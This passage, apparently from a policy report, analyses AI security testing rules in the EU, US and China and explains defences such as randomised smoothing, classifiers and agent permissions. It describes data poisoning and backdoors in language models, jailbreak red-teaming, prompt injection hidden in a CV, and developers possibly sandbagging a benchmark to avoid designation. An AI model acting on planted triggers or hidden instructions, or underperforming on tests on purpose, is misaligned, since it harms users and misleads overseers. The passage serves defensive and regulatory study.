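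Its testers build 40 such networks. Given a plain prompt, the model breaks into three of them, or 7.5%. Under the Code, however, signatories should draw out as much of a model's ability as the attackers in the threat model could. The testers therefore give the model the gang's usual tools, allow it several attempts, and use a version that does not refuse. This time it breaks into nine networks, or 22.5%, which exceeds the threshold. Because there are only 40 networks, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 12% to 38%. Such uncertainty is one reason the Code requires a safety margin.

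The provider may now add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring accounts for signs of an attack. Red-teamers must then test these safeguards by trying to get past them with jailbreaks. Independent outside evaluators also take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains its reasons in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Even so few samples let an official see whether an attempt recorded as a failure really failed or the test software crashed.

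The Code takes a similar approach to protecting model weights. The signatory states which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least outside criminals and insiders, and then has to show that its security is good enough to keep them out. In both cases, the company sets the standard and the AI Office can dispute it. This is weaker than a standard set by law but stronger than the White House commitments of 2023, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine its provider.

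### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

The United States has no federal requirement to test AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up voluntary testing before release.

A developer may ask the US government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days,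 and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

The order sets no pass mark for release, since the benchmark only determines whether a model is covered. It also rules out interpreting its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Critics doubt that this matters in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, called the scheme a de facto licensing regime. It pointed out that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration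 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Although the order gives the government no new power to stop a release, a developer that has just seen a competitor's model withdrawn may not feel free to refuse a test.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so its details are hard to judge. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to people who described the finished version to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Excluding open models is difficult to defend on security grounds, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The exclusion may reflect a wish not to burden American open models, and the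 government could do little about foreign ones under a voluntary scheme.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with other governments.

### California and New York

Two states have binding laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

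These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they test whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use, how they involve outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results.

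SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these tests. A developer complies if it does what its own framework describes, and it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. This could reward companies for promising little. The safeguard is that the frameworks are public, so competitors, journalists and customers can compare them. A developer that weakens its framework must also publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

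New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and brought the text close to that of California's law. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

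Congress could override both laws. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported.

### China's pass marks

China's 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the assessment method, including numerical requirements. It took effect in November 2025 and largely continues a technical document from 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a provider that wants to register has little choice but to follow it.

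| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

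The provider draws the test questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that must cover 31 risks. The requirement in the last row is sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing every question.

"Security" has a broad meaning here. The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and, above all, content that conflicts with "core socialist values", so much of the testing concerns political censorship. The scores mostly measure replies to prepared questions. A model with a perfect score could still be easy to jailbreak, because an attacker would keep rewording a question until the model answered it.

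### A fixed mark or an appropriate level

A fixed pass mark has advantages, whatever one thinks of what it tests. A small company knows what to do and roughly what it will cost. An inspector can repeat the test, and a provider that falls short cannot argue that 85% was appropriate in its case. Article 15 will not have these advantages until standards, guidelines or court rulings clarify what "appropriate" means.

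However, a model that is slightly below the required standard can still pass by luck. A model that answers 89% of all possible test questions acceptably does not meet China's 90% mark, but it will pass about one time in six on a random sample of 1,000 questions. If the provider can draw five samples without disclosing it and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 60%. A rule that sets a pass mark therefore also needs to specify how many attempts count.

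A model can also get a high average score while failing completely on a few risks. The Chinese standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the more serious risks, so in a bank of 2,000 questions, one of these risks may account for only 2.5% of the total. A model could answer every question on three such risks unacceptably, answer all the others acceptably, and still score 92.5%.

Security adds another difficulty, because an attack's success rate depends on how hard the tester tries and which inputs they use. In a one-pixel attack, for example, an attacker changes a single pixel to fool an image classifier. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that success rates were frequently around 72%. Most of the studies used tiny images, often 32 by 32 pixels, where one pixel carries a lot of information. Detailed photographs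 are less vulnerable. A rule that capped the success rate at, say, 10% would mean little unless it also fixed the image size and the number of attempts. Few of the studies reported the number of attempts.

Attackers also adapt, and a law written in 2021 with a list of attacks and a pass mark would probably have left out prompt injection. A provider could have passed every test and still been vulnerable to it. The "appropriate" standard avoids this by following the state of the art. A law could reasonably fix the test procedure in detail, including the sample size, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and the number of permitted attempts, and let the acceptable failure rate vary with the stakes. The European draft already has clauses for several of these details. Fixed thresholds make more sense for narrow classes of system with similar risks, such as tools that rank job applicants, than for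 all high-risk systems.

### Proposals for stricter duties

Morshed and colleagues would go further. They propose a regulatory framework for one-pixel attacks that includes robustness testing, incident disclosure and safety thresholds for each field of use, with roles for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. However, they acknowledge that the attack has limited practical use because it requires exact control over the digital image, and that a real camera adds noise and compression that can undo the change. These limits suggest some caution about making a rule so specific, since a legal duty to test for this one attack could take money from tests for more likely ones.

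A broader proposal is to make adversarial testing mandatory and hold providers liable for harm caused by systems they have not tested. Liability would apply even to companies that inspectors never visit, and it would give insurers a reason to ask for test results. It would work badly if any test were enough to avoid liability, because a provider could run a weak one. Courts would then have to decide whether the testing was adequate, a problem that Article 15 also raises.

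A milder version would leave liability as it is but shift the burden of proof, so that the provider of an untested system has to show that the lack of testing didn't cause the harm. European law is moving partly in this direction. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 15 applies, a missing security test could help an injured patient win a case, but not a rejected job applicant, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not unfair decisions.

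In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for a stronger version of the June order, arguing that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make a federal test binding, especially since the order disclaims any power to require a test.

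### Cost, vagueness and box-ticking

Companies object that testing is expensive and slow. Skilled red-teamers are scarce, and a month's delay can be costly when competitors release new models every few weeks. Some rules allow for this. The American state laws reserve their main duties for companies with large revenues, and ETSI's standard lets organisations consider cost when they choose how to control a risk. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, argues that providers would have to make sure their products work anyway, and that the requirements are there for "substandard operators". This argument is convincing for accuracy, because customers notice errors. It is less convincing for security, because a company can save money by neglecting it for years before anyone attacks, which is also the best reason to have a rule.

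Fortune (2026) found that some smaller American AI companies are unhappy that the June order's thresholds and list of trusted partners are secret. The order places no burden on them if they stay out, but a company that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare for them, and it may have to compete with partners who saw the strongest models first.

This is one form of a more general complaint about vagueness. A source told Axios for a later *Scoop* (2026) that the definition of a covered model amounts to telling industry "you know what I mean". Keeping the benchmark itself secret is defensible, since developers could train a model to do badly on a published test and thus avoid the designation. That argument doesn't justify secrecy about the procedure, such as who reviews a model and what happens afterwards. Defenders of Article 15's vague wording usually say that standards will supply the detail,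 but this is less persuasive now that the standards have missed their deadline, and prEN 18282 may leave providers to decide the hardest question, how much is enough.

However, precise rules may lead companies to do only what is needed to tick boxes. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, divides the evidence for Article 15 into two lists. The first has yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. The second requires judgement, for instance about whether those tests were thorough and covered all relevant scenarios. A provider can truthfully answer yes to everything on the first list after one afternoon of weak test attacks, and an overworked inspector may never check the second.

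Even a poor test report has some use, because it commits the provider to an account of what it tried and what happened, which a regulator, customer or court can later compare with events. They have almost nothing to check if the provider only certifies that testing took place. The comparison works best if the report gives the attacks, the number of attempts and some raw results, such as the random samples that the Code of Practice requires.

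## What technical defences can and cannot guarantee

The security rules described so far mostly leave the choice of defence to the provider, so an inspector needs to know what kind of evidence each defence can produce. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that holds against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Most come only with test results, which show how the defence performed against the attacks the testers tried.

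### Adversarial training

Developers who use adversarial training attack their own model while they train it. For each training image x with correct label y, they search for the small alteration a that raises the model's loss the most. They then adjust the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Over the whole dataset, they are trying to solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖a‖ ≤ r} L(θ, x + a, y) ]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over the training data, ‖a‖ is the size of the alteration (for example, the largest change to any one pixel), and r is the largest size the developers consider. The search takes most of the computation. If it runs for ten steps, each update of the weights needs roughly ten extra passes through the model.

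Jiang and colleagues still rate adversarial training as the most effective defence for models that process images. They also find that defences tuned to one kind of attack often do worse against other kinds, and that defences that need less computation tend to protect against fewer kinds of attack.

The evidence is the model's accuracy on attacked test images, which can overstate but not understate its accuracy against the worst possible alterations to those images. If a provider attacks 1,000 X-rays and its model still classifies 700 correctly, the model's worst-case accuracy on those X-rays is at most 70%, because a better search might have found alterations that fool it on more of them. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, this figure is reasonable evidence of a measure against adversarial examples if the report states the training limit r and the attack used. It is weak evidence about anything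 outside that limit, such as a sticker on the film or a rotated image.

### Randomised smoothing

With randomised smoothing, the result no longer depends on the tester's skill. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs them all through an ordinary image classifier and returns the most common answer. A small alteration to the original image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, which still mostly overlaps with the old one, so the vote can't change much.

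A theorem turns this intuition into a guarantee. The winning answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On a noisy copy, the classifier gives its most common answer with probability p_A and its second most common with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of an alteration, which is compared with R, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

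Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No alteration smaller than 0.64 can change the answer, even one chosen by an attacker.

In practice, a guarantee of 0.64 covers only small changes. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 512 by 512 greyscale X-ray equally, the guarantee covers about 0.00125 per pixel, a third of the step between neighbouring shades in an ordinary 256-shade image. If the attacker changes only one pixel, the guarantee covers a shift of up to 0.64, so it does not cover turning a black pixel white, which is a shift of 1.

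The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because the provider has to estimate p_A and p_B from samples and use cautious bounds. Certifying one image can take thousands of passes through the model. More noise widens the radius only as long as the classifier still recognises the noisy images. The guarantee covers only stability, and a wrong diagnosis can be stable, so providers should report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies up to a given radius. The hospital also has to run the full vote on every scan, because the underlying classifier has no guarantee by itself.

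Certified accuracy is about the best evidence an inspector can get, because checking it takes arithmetic and computing time rather than a team of skilled attackers. But the provider still has to show that realistic attacks stay within the certified radius, which the theorem does not prove.

The difficulty is worse for text, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting one word turns "I have never been dismissed" into "I have been dismissed", while "Rank this CV first" and "Put the present applicant at the top of your list" are the same request with no words in common. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, and they can certify that changing a few words will not alter the model's answer. But a sentence hidden in a CV is longer than a few words, and the applicant can reword it freely. A proof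 that covered every rewording would need a mathematical definition of which texts share a meaning, and nobody has one.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could insert. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

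The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, normally about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. They ran every combination three times.

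With 100 poisoned documents the attack did not reliably work on any model, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably worse text, and the models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents ended with rises above 200. In fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model, the result also depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

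So a provider cannot argue that its dataset is too large to poison. Anthropic says it does not know whether the finding holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor in the study's smaller experiments, but the researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that some do in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal them.

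### Filtering data and checking its origin

One defence against poisoned documents is to filter out abnormal-looking text before training. A provider can test its filter by planting poisoned documents and counting how many it catches. The resulting rate applies only to the kinds of poison the provider thought to plant. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive data-level defences.

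Having people read a sample of the data is no substitute. A sample can be used to estimate how much of a dataset is bad, but 250 poisoned documents are a danger even when their share of the data is far too small for a sample to detect. Suppose the 260 billion tokens for the largest model in the 2025 study came from 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, 250 of them poisoned. A reviewer who reads 4,000 documents at random, the minimum under China's standard, has about a 0.4% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about three million. A dataset with one bad document in 4,000 would also easily pass the Chinese standard, which requires 96% to be acceptable.

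Provenance checks rely on where a document came from instead of what it looks like. The developer records the source and date of each file along with its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file. If the people who compile a list of web pages publish a hash for each page, a developer who downloads the pages later can discard any that have changed. This would stop an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces its content, but not one who published the poisoned content before the list existed.

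The threat also exists outside laboratories. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. The paper recommends combining secure infrastructure, data audits, model audits and monitoring during use, but describes all four as "significantly underdeveloped".

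Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The defender has this advantage only if the developer has kept the data, or at least a record of it. An inspector can also check such a record under Article 15.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

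Many organisations use models that someone else trained. They never see the training data, so they can only examine the model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

The teams in the programme settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of models already known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but the signal gets weaker as models get larger. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing, and a large language model accepts too many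 possible inputs to search them all.

Both methods also flag some clean models, because models can learn accidental triggers from ordinary training data. For example, a classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted one, so an alarm can reveal a real weakness without showing that anyone tampered with the model.

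High detection scores may not hold up when backdoors are less reliable. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models in a test set where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models the typical drop in performance was slight. Still, an attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor if it is harder to find.

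Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the company's finding that backdoored models tend to leak the training examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts to them. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and can miss other types of backdoor.

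An independent check in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found less leakage, with only one of 512 random outputs from a backdoored model relating to the backdoor. This is not quite a fair test of the scanner, because the trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase, and Microsoft prompts the model with particular formatting markers to encourage leakage.

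*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of backdoor detection so far, covering about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy for comparison. The simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each one produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the candidates themselves, which a real defender could not do. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so ranking first was not informative. Some backdoors had no trigger word and made the model hostile whenever a certain person came up. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

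Removing a backdoor is also uncertain. Reese and colleagues call it an unsolved problem because a defender who has weakened a backdoor cannot be sure that none of it remains. A deployer that finds a backdoor would probably do better to replace the model than to repair it. A clean scan shows that the provider looked for backdoors, which is relevant to a duty to have detection measures, but it is poor evidence that the model has none. A deployer that can reach the model only through a provider's interface can't run a scan that needs the weights.

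### Classifiers around a language model

Developers of large language models often add classifiers, separate smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. To train the classifiers, the developers write a "constitution", a document that defines which content is permitted and which is harmful, and use a language model to generate many examples of both. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

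*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's system, which judges each answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless on its own. A check that reuses the main model's internal calculations, and so needs little extra compute, screens all the traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more compute. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. A service that handles ten million exchanges a day would therefore have 5,000 flags a day instead of 38,000, many of them presumably on harmless requests.

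Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for the final system, but none of them found one. A universal jailbreak was defined as a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Some of the other figures are less conclusive. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to a newer design that reads requests and answers together. The newer design's rate is less than half the older one's, but both rates are based on few weaknesses. If the designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about one time in four.

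This is the kind of evidence the EU's Code of Practice calls for when it requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their safeguards. However, the evidence is narrow: a classifier trained to recognise questions about weapons does nothing about instructions hidden in a CV, which may look like ordinary office prose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have failed against attackers who adapt to them, so no one should expect a good result to last.

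### Limits on what an agent may do

If nobody can reliably stop a model from following a planted instruction, the next best defence is to limit the damage. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can act as well as write. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reports that the limits on coding agents already used by companies include sandboxes (closed-off environments), human approval, and lists of allowed or forbidden commands.

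A planted instruction can override a line in the prompt that tells an agent not to send email, but a limit enforced by ordinary software outside the model applies whatever the model has read. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts such a limit in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. The kernel, seL4, is unusual because its developers have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires.

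The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks containing prompt injections. For each task, they gave the agent permission to use only the functions in the benchmark's own solution, such as reading a bank statement. The model still saw a description of every function and could try to call any, but the kernel blocked calls it had no permission to make. Because the prompt stayed the same, the researchers could attribute any difference in results to the permissions. Setting permissions this way assumes that someone knows in advance which functions a task will need, which is easier for a benchmark than for an employee's open-ended request.

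Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent misuse of the actions it is still allowed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, a planted instruction can make it put confidential data into a plausible message. The CaMeL design addresses this by labelling each piece of data with its origin and checking the labels before every action. For example, it could allow an email to an address that the user typed and block one to an address taken from a web page.

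Sensible permissions would let the tool that ranks job applicants read one CV at a time and write one score. This would protect the employer's data, because a hidden instruction could not make the tool email other applicants' details to a stranger. But the instruction could still raise the score of the applicant who hid it, since the tool has permission to write scores, so the defence would do little to keep the ranking fair to the other applicants.

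Permissions have a great advantage as evidence over most tests of a model, because an auditor does not need to predict what the model will do. The auditor can confirm that a tool cannot send email, for example, by reading its list of permissions. This conclusion holds as long as the software that enforces the list is correct, and engineers have decades of experience in checking that kind of software. Such evidence does much to meet a legal duty concerning unauthorised actions, but it does not show whether the permitted actions are right.

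### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people and documents in the training data. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, and therefore how much anyone can learn about that record from the model. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

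Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M outputs the trained model. The inequality means that including a record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as without it, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, no record would make any difference, so the model could not learn anything from the data.

Suppose the hospital uses differential privacy to train a model on patients with a rare disease. If we ignore δ, an attacker who initially thinks it 50% likely that a certain person was among the patients can never become more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure by studying the model. That limit is 73% when ε = 1 but 99.97% when ε = 8, which is almost no limit. The public therefore learns very little when a provider advertises differential privacy without stating ε.

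The usual way to train such a model changes one step of ordinary training. For each example in a batch, the software calculates the adjustment to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example. It shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed length, sums the adjustments, and adds random noise before changing the weights. It also tracks the total ε as training proceeds. The noise makes the model less accurate, sometimes more so for small groups.

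Differential privacy's guarantee covers every attack that infers something about one record from the model, including membership inference, and it still holds if someone steals the weights. No output filter can match that. But the guarantee applies to individual records, and the same information often appears in more than one. If k records contain the same secret, the bound weakens from ε to kε. A news article copied onto 200 websites gets almost no protection when each web page counts as one record. For the same reason, differential privacy is a poor defence against poisoning with 250 documents. With ε = 1, 250 records could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^250, which is practically no limit. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about people in general. A model may learn from patient records that smoking causes lung cancer and then guess correctly that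 a smoker is at risk, whether or not that smoker's record was in the data.

The AI Act sets no maximum ε. A law could easily set one, but checking compliance would be harder. An outsider who queries the model may be able to show that ε is larger than the provider states, by identifying training records more reliably than the stated value allows. Queries cannot show that ε is as small as stated, so an auditor needs the training code and logs, and has to check that the provider counted every training run that used the data.

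### What a clean test leaves open

Apart from the few proofs, all this evidence comes from tests with a limited number of trials. Suppose a system gets 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

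If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. Small tests can rule out only high failure rates. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents an automated jailbreak test with 25 cases. A model that passed all 25 could still fail on up to 11% of similar attacks. All nine models tested were vulnerable to some degree.

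Lempinen and colleagues stress that one run is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Running the same 25 cases 40 times measures more precisely how the model handles those 25 attacks, but it is not equivalent to 1,000 independent trials and does not show how the model would handle other attacks. The language model that judged whether each attack succeeded also made about two mistakes in every 25 cases (92% accuracy), so a test with no recorded failures may include some that the judge missed.

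The 0.3% figure also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That may be roughly true for accidental errors if the provider samples from actual X-rays or CVs, at least until the inputs change over time. It is false for attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If a model fails on one wording in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 wordings will miss the problem 99% of the time. An attacker who tries 300,000 wordings with a script has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time and publish it. A backdoor trigger is an extreme example of a rare input that causes failure.

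Red-teaming is more realistic because the testers search for weaknesses as attackers do, but for the same reason nobody can convert its results into a failure rate. The results are better treated as an estimate of the work an attack takes. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak of the older classifier system. The only one found against the system that reads requests and answers together took 100 hours.

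Even such an estimate depends on who does the testing. Participants in the company's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to a later version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all the test questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. A regulator that had seen only the bounty results would have overestimated the system's resistance to jailbreaks, even though the test was large and careful.

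## Laws that require developers to disclose training data

Anyone who wants to check a model for poisoned data needs to know where its training data came from, and for most large models only the developer knows. Article 53 of the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish some of this information, the first for general-purpose models and the second for generative AI systems. Legislators wrote both laws mainly with copyright holders and consumers in mind, so the published summaries suit those groups better than people checking for poisoned data.

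Standard forms for describing data are older than either law. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a trained model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups of people. The two laws require much of the same information as a datasheet, but neither requires developers to report a model's performance by group.

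### The European template

Every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training data, even if the model is open-source. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that the model retrieves while answering a question.

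In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the date the model went on the EU market, and names any existing model it is based on. The provider then ticks the types of data it used and a size range for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, so a provider that ticks it discloses very little about how much text it used. The provider also states when it last collected data and describes the languages in the data. It has to describe regional or demographic characteristics only if that information is relevant and readily available.

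The second part covers the sources, and the required detail depends on the type of source. The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset that anyone can download for free. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A general description is enough for the others. If a provider used 5 trillion tokens from public text datasets, for example, it must name every dataset of more than 150 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated books of 100,000 tokens each contains 20 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the total, so the provider would not have to name it.

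The provider has to state only that it has licences from rightsholders and which types of data they cover, since the rightsholders already know about the deal. It has to name other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if their use is already public knowledge.

The rules are most detailed for web pages that the provider scraped itself. The provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages) and describe how they treat paywalls and websites' instructions not to crawl them. It must also state the months of collection, the kinds of site scraped, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. After a crawl of 2 million domains, a large provider would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

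This list covers only what the provider scraped or had others scrape for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset. A provider that got all its web text from Common Crawl would name the archive, link to it and describe in general terms how it selected pages, but would list no domains. Outsiders could look up which sites are in the archive but not which pages the provider kept.

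The provider must also disclose whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describe those services. If it trained on synthetic data, meaning the output of another AI model, it must name that model, or describe it if it is not on the market. A last category covers all other data, such as scanned paper documents and examples written by paid workers.

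In the third part, on processing, the provider describes how it respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU copyright law allows. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, but it doesn't have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable or publish the proportions of its sources. Two models could have identical summaries even if Polish made up 0.1% of one model's training data and 10% of the other's.

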